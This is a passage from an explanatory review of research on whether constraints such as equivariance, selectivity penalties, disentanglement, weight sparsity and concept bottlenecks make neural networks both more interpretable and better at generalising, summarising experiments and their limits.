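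The symmetry may not account for the whole advantage. Brehmer and colleagues chose two similar designs, but the equivariant transformer stores positions, directions and rotations in a special form. They point out that it can represent free movement and gravity with very few internal numbers. They also measured compute as a theoretical count of operations, and two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. An ordinary transformer that uses the hardware better might therefore be the better choice in practice.

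Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grew with scale. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, using up to 34 million training examples. For each type of network, the error roughly followed F/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation and F and γ are fitted constants. A larger exponent γ means that the error falls faster as computation increases:

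| Network | How it treats directions in space | Exponent γ | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Equivariant quantities more detailed than vectors | 0.403 | 40% |

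Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same order when they measured training time on identical hardware, which partly answers the objection about theoretical counts. But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. For example, GemNet-OC sends messages that depend on four atoms at once. Giving eSEN a more detailed description of directions also increased its exponent, even though this keeps the symmetry and lets the network represent more. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from what a network can express within the symmetry rather than from the functions the symmetry removes.

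In the study's cleanest comparison, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh encouraged equivariance without enforcing it, by adding a penalty to the unconstrained network for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The penalty did not change the exponent for computation. Because the network had to process six versions of every molecule, it needed about six times as much computation to reach the same error. This penalty was no substitute for an equivariant design, but they tried only one simple version, and another might do better.

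Augmentation did not make up for the missing constraint either. When the researchers trained on only 1 per cent of the molecules for 100 passes, the unconstrained network overfitted. Augmentation prevented the overfitting and restored the earlier exponent, but the gap between this network and eSEN continued to grow. Brehmer and colleagues had found that augmentation could close the gap in a similar setting. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of network, and neither study explains the disagreement.

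### When a correct symmetry helps and when it hurts

More recent experiments also give mixed results. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compared image classifiers trained from scratch on nine data sets, using quarter-turn rotations. On eight of them, the equivariant network was the most accurate, followed by an invariant one, whose output does not depend on rotation. An unconstrained network came third, and the same network with augmentation came last. The equivariant network's lead shrank as the training set grew. The equivariant network also led in several tests on images from a different source, by about 15 points when the researchers trained on pets and tested on dogs.

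The invariant network came second, which is consistent with the idea that a restriction can remove too much. An equivariant network can keep track of an object's orientation and use it in later layers.

The same symmetry can also help one design and hurt another. Simulations of turbulent flow can't follow the smallest eddies, so they use a separate model to estimate how those eddies affect the larger flow. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) tested neural networks as that model. Among networks that used the flow in a surrounding region, the equivariant one had a lower error than its unconstrained rivals at every training size, with or without augmentation. When the networks instead used the flow at a single point, the equivariant one had a higher error than its rivals at every training size. The symmetry was physically correct in both cases,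 so how designers impose it must matter too.

One possible reason is that an equivariant architecture can exclude functions that have the required symmetry. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) proves that the constraint can limit what a two-layer ReLU network can represent. A larger equivariant network can compensate, and may still have a smaller set of admissible solutions than the unconstrained network. Sartor and colleagues found a similar problem in monotone networks.

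The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes advice to always or never enforce equivariance as unhelpful. It notes that equivariant networks can need careful tuning, and that a network that improves faster with more data isn't necessarily more accurate when data are scarce.

The case for building in the symmetry is strongest when the training data cover only some orientations. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tested small networks on such data. Ordinary networks did not catch up with an equivariant one even with 313 times as many parameters and 16 times as much data. The best ordinary network scored about 0.34 on a measure of departure from exact symmetry, while the equivariant network scored less than a millionth. When the training data covered every orientation, augmentation let ordinary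 networks match the equivariant one on the task, though their symmetry remained inexact.

If a network is equivariant to rotation, anyone can predict how rotating the input will change the output without looking inside the network. Someone who has checked the predicted forces on a molecule in one orientation has therefore checked them in all orientations.

But equivariance doesn't guarantee that the first prediction is correct, or show how the network arrived at it. If an equivariant network overestimates a force by 20 per cent in one orientation, it will do so in every orientation. Its layers can be as hard to follow, or to simulate by hand, as those of an ordinary transformer. Equivariance therefore supports the generalisation hypothesis in many settings, but it supports the interpretability hypothesis only for questions about the symmetry itself.

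### Making units respond to a single class

Other experiments aim to make the parts of a network interpretable. In image classifiers, researchers have often looked for units that respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats, because such units are easy to describe. It was unclear whether networks need them. Earlier studies mostly switched off units in trained networks, which can't show whether the networks had to learn such units. Removing a unit may also have little effect because another unit does the same job.

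Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead changed how selective the units became during training. They measured the selectivity of a unit as

(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and b is its average activity for all the other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

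The researchers then added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalised average selectivity. This was a soft constraint rather than a hard limit, but they could adjust it without changing the architecture or data. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy. An 18-layer network trained without a selectivity penalty had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.6 per cent of test images correctly. A moderate penalty lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, with accuracy about the same as without one. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20.

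Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy on both data sets. On Tiny ImageNet, even the weakest reward for selectivity measurably reduced accuracy, and a strong one cut it to about 25 per cent. At one intermediate strength, networks penalised for selectivity were about six percentage points more accurate than networks rewarded for it.

The penalty might merely have spread a network's response to cats over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations of units. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the penalty had not merely spread the selectivity across units. In the last two layers before the output, however, it had little effect on the selectivity of these combinations.

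These results are good evidence against the shared-cause hypothesis for this kind of readability, since making units easier to label made the networks less accurate. They don't cover every kind of readable unit. A unit that detects fur, for example, would respond to cats, dogs and bears, so it would get a low score even if its meaning were stable. Forcing units in early layers to specialise in a final category may leave too few to detect features that many categories share. The tests also measured only in-distribution accuracy.

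Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, for 90 passes through the data. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass, then fell over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training caused a lasting loss of accuracy, but the same penalty did almost no harm if it began after the first pass.

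The networks therefore seem to have needed selective units only briefly, at the start of training. The early and late layers held similar information at that stage. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network first learns a crude shortcut, in which late layers reuse simple class signals from early ones. They have not established why this helps later learning. Rewarding selectivity during the first passes through the training data did not improve accuracy.

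Their study also shows that inspecting a trained network can mislead researchers about which units matter. In the early and middle layers, switching off the most selective units, which are the easiest to name, did less damage than switching off units at random. In the final group of layers, it did more.

### Separating the factors in an image

A more ambitious kind of readable representation, called a disentangled representation, separates all the factors that determine an input. For a picture of a single object, one internal number might stand for shape, another for size and a third for horizontal position. Such a representation should be easier to interpret, and many researchers hoped that it would also generalise better. A network trained on squares elsewhere in the picture and on other shapes on the right could then draw a square on the right.

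Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with networks called variational autoencoders. An encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, and a decoder tries to redraw the picture from them. Some versions add a penalty that encourages the numbers to represent separate factors. The researchers trained networks with different penalties on two collections of artificial pictures, and withheld certain pictures in three ways:

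- In the easiest test, they withheld one narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom-right corner.
- In a harder test, they withheld every picture that combined two particular values, such as all squares on the right-hand side. The networks still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- In the extrapolation test, they withheld every object on the right-hand side.

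All the networks passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled they were. When the task was to redraw a square on the right, the less disentangled networks tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

The penalties never separated the factors perfectly, so Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors as inputs. The decoder still failed to draw the missing combinations. This is strong evidence that separate factors are not enough for generalising to those combinations, because no encoder could have supplied a more disentangled representation.

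The encoder can fail as well. In a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) used a task that produced almost perfectly disentangled representations of the training pictures. Given a withheld combination, such as a square on the right, the encoder often represented it as something familiar. Someone who inspected the network only on training pictures would have found one number for each factor, and might have trusted those numbers on new pictures where they were wrong. The apparent meanings were not stable enough to meet the second sense of interpretability.

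In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder network to draw a single blob at a position (x, y), with x and y given as separate inputs. The training pictures covered every value of x and every value of y, but none had a blob in a large central area. When given a position in that area, the network drew several blobs, because it overlaid memorised pictures that matched x on others that matched y.

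Measurements of each layer showed that the network gradually mixed the two coordinates again. Separating the inputs had not restricted what later layers did with them. Liang and colleagues obtained accurate drawings in the missing area when they forced the network to express each coordinate separately as a pattern of pixels. They did this either by changing the architecture and adding a penalty or by choosing suitable training pictures. Similarly, in Aguilar and colleagues' power-law experiment, logarithms helped only when the rest of the model was also restricted to straight lines.

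Some evidence favours disentanglement. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports that CLIP models, which are trained to match images with text, were more accurate on unfamiliar pairs of adjectives and objects when their representations were more disentangled. This is only a correlation, and other differences between the models may have affected both disentanglement and accuracy.

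*FlowComposer* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained a network to recognise attributes and objects in combinations it had not seen, with and without a module that separates attributes from objects. Removing the module clearly reduced overall performance on every data set. But the separation was far from complete, because the part for attributes still contained a lot of information about objects, and vice versa. On some data sets the module also discarded useful information. The benefit may therefore come from partial separation, which would make the parts harder to interpret than their names suggest.

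These results may differ because of how the factors interact. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes work in which highly disentangled models failed on new combinations when one factor changed the effect of another. Shape and position interact this way in a picture, because the pixels that make up a square depend on where the square is, so reading the two values correctly is only part of the task.

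### Readable features from more varied data

All of these experiments changed the network or its training loss, whereas *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) changed the training data. The researchers trained a network by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and other hazards to reach a coin. A program generates the game's levels at random, so the researchers could vary the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000.

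They trained two networks for each number of levels and tested them on new ones. For each network, they extracted eight features, which were combinations of units in one of the middle layers. Two researchers then judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the network's estimate of success in a sensible way. The table averages the published results over both networks and, for the features, over both judges:

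| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels, so they differed mainly in how well they performed on new ones. The networks trained on 100 levels seem to have memorised roughly how long each level lasted, and their features often responded to irrelevant objects in the background. When there are too many levels to memorise, a network has to recognise coins, enemies and obstacles instead, which people also have names for.

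This is some of the best evidence for a shared cause, but the cause appears to be the data. The architecture allowed the same functions throughout. When the levels were more varied, fewer of those functions fitted the training data, and the ones that did tended to generalise better and be easier to interpret. In this case, a designer could get both benefits without a hard limit on the network.

The relationship did not hold between 100 and 1,000 levels, where success on new levels rose by 11 percentage points while the share of interpretable features fell slightly. The judgements were also subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge considered 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges didn't know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from its behaviour. They also stopped judging once they thought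 the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diverse data produce interpretable features "highly unproven".

The researchers tested some of their interpretations by intervening in a network trained on many levels. They identified a feature that appeared to detect buzzsaws and edited the weights to remove its influence. The share of levels that the network failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed, so the label was at least partly faithful. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them. The edited network must therefore still have been detecting many buzzsaws by a route that the researchers had not identified.

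## Inspecting networks with most weights set to zero

Networks often spread information across several neurons, as the buzzsaw experiment suggested. A single neuron also commonly responds to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars.

One explanation for both problems is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being a word in French. Under superposition, a feature is represented by a combination of neurons that also help represent other features.

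Suppose a network has two neurons for three features, A, B and C. Feature A sets the neurons' activities to (1, 0), B sets them to (−0.5, 0.87) and C sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). A later ReLU neuron that receives only the first activity outputs 1 when A is present alone and 0 when B or C is, so it detects A. Other ReLU neurons can detect B and C from weighted sums of both activities. If A and B are present together, the activities add to (0.5, 0.87) and the detector for A outputs only 0.5. Such errors matter little if the features rarely occur together, and the network can represent three features with two neurons. But the first neuron's activity depends on all three features, so it can't be labelled with just one of them.

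Superposition uses fewer neurons but more connections. The network in this example needs five nonzero weights to set the two activities and five more to detect the features. With one neuron per feature, it would need only three for each step. Capping the number of nonzero weights while allowing plenty of neurons therefore puts superposition at a disadvantage. Unlike the earlier reward for class-selective neurons, this cap does not specify what any neuron should respond to.

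Superposition may affect some layers more than others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used simple classifiers to detect a feature from only a few of a language model's neurons. Early layers seemed to represent many features in superposition, while some neurons in middle layers each appeared to represent a single feature.

### A restriction on activity that a later step weakened

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to discourage superposition by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

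SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns a layer's list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. Activity in a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. The same total spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that relies on many neurons at once therefore gets weaker.

The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a common step that rescales a layer's activities to a standard overall size, recovered the lost performance.

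They then compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, using 60 neurons from each model. Some of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw passages that strongly activated it and had one or two minutes to find a rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 per cent in the ordinary model to 42 per cent in the SoLU model.

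LayerNorm may also have reintroduced superposition. Dividing all its inputs by four doesn't change its output, so it can restore features that SoLU has shrunk. With LayerNorm, the network computes exactly what it would if the activation were x × eˣ, which involves no competition between neurons. The competition affects only the numbers that researchers inspect before LayerNorm.

One of the researchers examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Its weaker activity was unrelated to those words much more often after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to read but probably hid others, which could lead people to believe wrongly that they had understood them all. They later said they had lost confidence in their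 test, because a neuron's strongest responses are a poor guide to what it does the rest of the time.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead capped the number of nonzero weights. They started each training run with all the weights in use and gradually lowered the cap, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough. They also limited the neurons' activity much more mildly, allowing about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero.

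The models learned to predict Python code. To study them, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model had to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. In another, it had to remember whether a variable held a set or a piece of text, because Python adds to the two in different ways.

For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. The program gave an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron and each channel that carries numbers between layers. Switching a node off froze it at its average activity over the training data. The program adjusted the switches to reduce the sum of the task error and a penalty for each node left on. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.

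On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. (A dense model is an ordinary one, with almost no weights at zero.) When the researchers froze the nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed.

### How one model closes a quotation

The researchers worked out three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The clearest one, for quotation marks, relies on an *attention head*, a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each earlier position supplies a key and a value, and the current position supplies a query. The head copies values mostly from positions whose keys match the query.

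In the model's first layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's activity as its key and the second's as its value. The query is nearly constant, so the head always attends to an opening quotation mark and copies its type to the current position. The model then predicts a double mark if the value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

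The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Anyone who knows the signs of the weights can follow it by hand, so it is simulatable in the strict sense, at least for this task. The two neurons and the head's key and value have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those nine. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data. Only some did, so a label that is right for this task may be wrong elsewhere.

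The circuit for variable types was only partly readable. When the code creates a variable, one attention head copies the variable's name to the position that shows its type. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find that position and copies the type. This description covers the main steps, but the parts involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers doubt they could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

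### What the sparse models cost

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but lose most of that speed when a few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the extra computation, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

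Adding neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made the models more accurate and their circuits smaller. But the researchers could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still reports the high cost and this size limit.

Results from sparse models do not support the generalisation hypothesis for in-distribution data, because a sparse model predicts new code from the same source no better than a dense model that uses far less compute.

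To avoid this cost, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra components that translated between the two models' activations. They changed the value representing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

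### A failure that the circuit predicted

The third circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. Gao and colleagues found that the model uses averaging to compute how deeply the current item is nested.

A detector is active at every opening bracket. An attention head then attends equally to every position so far and outputs the detector's average activation over the text. A second head makes the model predict two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

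Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 at every other token (a word or symbol the model reads). After 20 tokens, its average output is 0.05 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.1 for a nested list with two, so a threshold between those values separates them. But after 200 tokens, the average for the nested list is 0.01, which is lower than the average for the short flat list.

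The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did so, not just the pruned circuit. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in a comment would raise the average, and adding some made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is good evidence for the interpretability hypothesis, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. It is also evidence against the idea that readability and generalisation improve together. Averaging works on short lists but fails on long ones, and the cap on weights did not rule it out. The researchers could foresee the failure because they understood the circuit, but the model still failed in the same way as models that nobody had understood.

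The explanation took considerable work and prior knowledge. The researchers simplified the circuit by hand, merging parts that seemed to do the same job. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own computation

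A pruned circuit can do a task well without showing how the full model does it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on small two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. The tasks were choosing a pronoun to match a name, choosing between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark.

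He first repeated the main comparison between sparse and dense models, but counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted connections. This matters because almost all of a dense model's weights are nonzero, so its circuits would contain more connections than a sparse model's even if they had no more nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

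Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, for which there was no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but it was still small.

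Pruning can create new behaviour because nodes in the complete model often cancel each other out. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 3. If pruning switches off the second, the model starts to answer "is". With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find combinations that produce almost any answer.

Some nodes also changed their roles. In one pruned circuit, a node was negative for female names and close to zero for everything else, whereas in the complete model it was positive for male names. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the complete model it concentrated on the name. The circuit still worked because the only values it had kept were strong at names and weak elsewhere. Someone reading the circuit would therefore not learn that the head attends mainly to the name in the complete model.

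Drori's last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the model must predict the final pronoun. He pruned the model on sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the complete model was right 81 per cent of the time, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. He ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits were wrong almost every time on same-gender sentences, so they were choosing the opposite gender to the second name.

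When several circuits fit the examples used for pruning, we can't tell from those examples which one the model actually uses, and the smallest may not be the right one. The same problem arises when a network learns from data, because different solutions can fit the same training examples.

LayerNorm also makes circuits look smaller than they are. Switching off most of the nodes reduces the total activity, and LayerNorm then scales up what remains, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori kept the rescaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised more like the complete model in one case, but less like it in a smaller model, so the correction did not fully solve the problem.

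Drori says his results show a flaw in the pruning method but are little evidence of whether sparse training is worthwhile. He switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. He now thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. His objection applies less to the bracket circuit, because its predictions held in the complete model.

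Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem. A stricter test, called *causal scrubbing*, gives each supposedly irrelevant node the activity it had on another random input instead of its average activity. They found this test much harder to satisfy and say that their circuits do not fully pass.

A reply to Drori's post suggested a different test. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an opponent chooses which of the others to switch off, aiming to make the circuit fail. A circuit that relies on convenient cancellations should break, because the opponent can leave one of the cancelling nodes on. The opponent must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in particular sentences and break faithful circuits too.

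### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the pruning problem is to leave the network whole and study a single weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an automated test that does this on ordinary text, without a task chosen in advance.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each describing the places where the weight matters. One program picked out the Python keywords "import" and "from".

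To score a description, the researchers again set the weight to zero, but restored it wherever the description applied. The description passed if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost accuracy and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. They excluded descriptions that applied to more than half of the text, since these could pass by being vague.

They kept the best description of each weight and tested it on text that had played no part in writing or choosing it. The strictest version used ten separate samples of new text and required a reliably high average score. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

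| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the most directly comparable because they have the same type of architecture. On the strictest test, the sparse one had about six times as many explained weights as the dense one. Much of the dense models' apparent readability on the original text was due to chance. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

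These results support the second sense of interpretability, in which a description still fits new inputs. But at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models did not pass the strictest test. Some of them may have simple roles that the descriptions could not capture, since the programs used only nearby tokens and could not refer to meaning. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when descriptions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight.

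A passing description also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Someone who knows that a weight matters at the word "import" still does not know whether it makes the next word more or less likely, or how it works with other weights.

### Removing weights after training

Engineers often remove most of the weights from a trained network to save memory, then train it a little more to recover its accuracy. If sparse weights were enough to make a network readable, this method would do so with much less compute. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether it makes image classifiers easier to interpret.

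Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a vision transformer, which classifies images, and gave it extra training. A control network received the same extra training but kept all its weights, in case the training itself changed how readable the network was.

The network divided more cleanly into groups of neurons as more weights were removed. Zhang scored this division by how strong the connections were within groups and how weak they were between groups, compared with the same weights in shuffled positions. The score rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 with 70 per cent of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90 per cent removed.

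The circuits did not become simpler. For each of 100 kinds of object, such as the American alligator, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decisions about that object. To guard against the problems Drori had found, Zhang limited how much LayerNorm could enlarge the remaining activity and required circuits to match the network's own decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang then compared circuits that matched their networks equally well.

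In the original network, the average circuit contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes, or about 11,000. In the networks from which the main method had removed most of the weights, it contained 15.6 to 15.9 per cent. These circuits had a third or a ninth as many weights as the original's, but at least as large a share of the remaining weights. Without the limit on LayerNorm, the circuits of the sparser networks could look smaller than the original's.

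Zhang also checked that the circuits were meaningful. Removing 70 per cent of the weights without further training cut accuracy on alligators from 92 to 48 per cent. Restoring the weights in the original alligator circuit brought it back to 92 per cent. Across all 100 kinds of object, restoring the weights in an object's own circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent. So the circuits seem to contain what each decision depends on, although 11,000 nodes are too many for a person to read.

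Zhang suggests that training under a cap on nonzero weights lets a network organise its computation around the few it is allowed, whereas removing weights after training leaves a sparser version of a computation that is already tangled. This explanation is untested, because the study did not train a sparse vision transformer from scratch. The result still shows that the number of zeros in a network is a poor measure of how easy it is to interpret.

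Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had more success with networks that were already trained. They approximated a table of weights, W, by the product of two tables, A and B, both mostly zeros. This creates new units between A and B, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. Circuits made from these units generally needed fewer connections than circuits from rival methods with equally accurate replacements. Ordinary factorisations that reproduced W exactly but lacked the zeros did not give the same advantage, so the sparse connections seem to have helped.

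The method worked on one weight matrix in a model with 27 billion weights and, after some further training, on all 48 main matrices of a much smaller model. It avoids training a sparse model from scratch. But its users are studying an approximation to the original network, and they still need to check small circuits made from its units for faithfulness.

### Small circuits in ordinary language models

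The case for sparse training also depends on how hard ordinary networks are to read, and they may be easier to read than many researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model with eight billion weights. In the main task, the model had to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and freezing them removed almost all of it.

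Earlier studies often missed these small circuits because they looked at each layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons' activities. Looking at the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better method to estimate each neuron's effect, and with both changes, circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a few active features.

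They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The program selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. But changing the group for the idea of a state did not alter the model's top answer.

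This weakens the argument that networks need special training before their neurons can be useful to researchers, but it does not show that the dense model is as readable as a sparse one. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons are a bigger obstacle, because the researchers had to keep about 100,000 of them to reproduce just over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb, compared with nine in the quotation circuit. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but limiting the number of nonzero weights seems to simplify the connections much more than it reduces the number of neurons.

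These dense circuits may also have some of the faults that Drori found. He expects methods that rank parts by their estimated effects to be more faithful than methods that search for the best-performing combination, but he wants someone to check this. The researcher who proposed the opponent test suspects that recent work on neurons has the same problem with cancellation, but had not verified it.

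## Measuring what passes through human-named concepts

Researchers who inspect a sparse network have to work out what its parts mean after training, whereas people choose the meanings first in a concept bottleneck model. They list concepts, such as features of a bird, and label the training images with them. The network's encoder turns each image into one value per concept, and its predictor computes the answer from those values alone.

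Suppose a model has to recognise one species, which has black wings and a hooked beak. Its first value is "wing colour", from 0 for white to 1 for black. Its second is "beak shape", from 0 for straight to 1 for hooked. The predictor computes

score = 4 × wing colour + 4 × beak shape − 6

and answers yes if the score is positive. For one photograph, the encoder gives 0.9 for wing colour and 0.2 for beak shape. The score is 3.6 + 0.8 − 6 = −1.6, so the answer is no. A birdwatcher looks at the photograph, sees that the beak is hooked and changes 0.2 to 1. The score rises to 1.6 and the answer becomes yes.

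Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention. Someone who can recognise a hooked beak, but not the species, can use it to improve the prediction. Anyone can also work out the predictor's output by doing the sum. But the encoder is still an ordinary network with perhaps millions of weights, so the design makes only the last step readable.

### How a concept score can carry other information

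Suppose two species, A and B, both have black wings and hooked beaks. A model that used only the true concept values could not tell them apart. But the encoder might give wing colour a value of 0.70 for A and 0.71 for B. If the predictor computes 1,000 × (wing colour − 0.705), it gets −5 for A and 5 for B. The usual conversion to probabilities turns these into a 0.7 per cent chance and a 99.3 per cent chance that the bird is B.

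The second decimal place now identifies the species, so the scores leak information that has nothing to do with wing colour. A test of concept accuracy would not detect this leakage because both scores still round to 1. But correcting a score can make the model misidentify the bird. If a birdwatcher correctly confirms that a bird of species A has black wings and changes 0.70 to 1, the predictor's result jumps from −5 to 295, and the model identifies the bird as B with near certainty.

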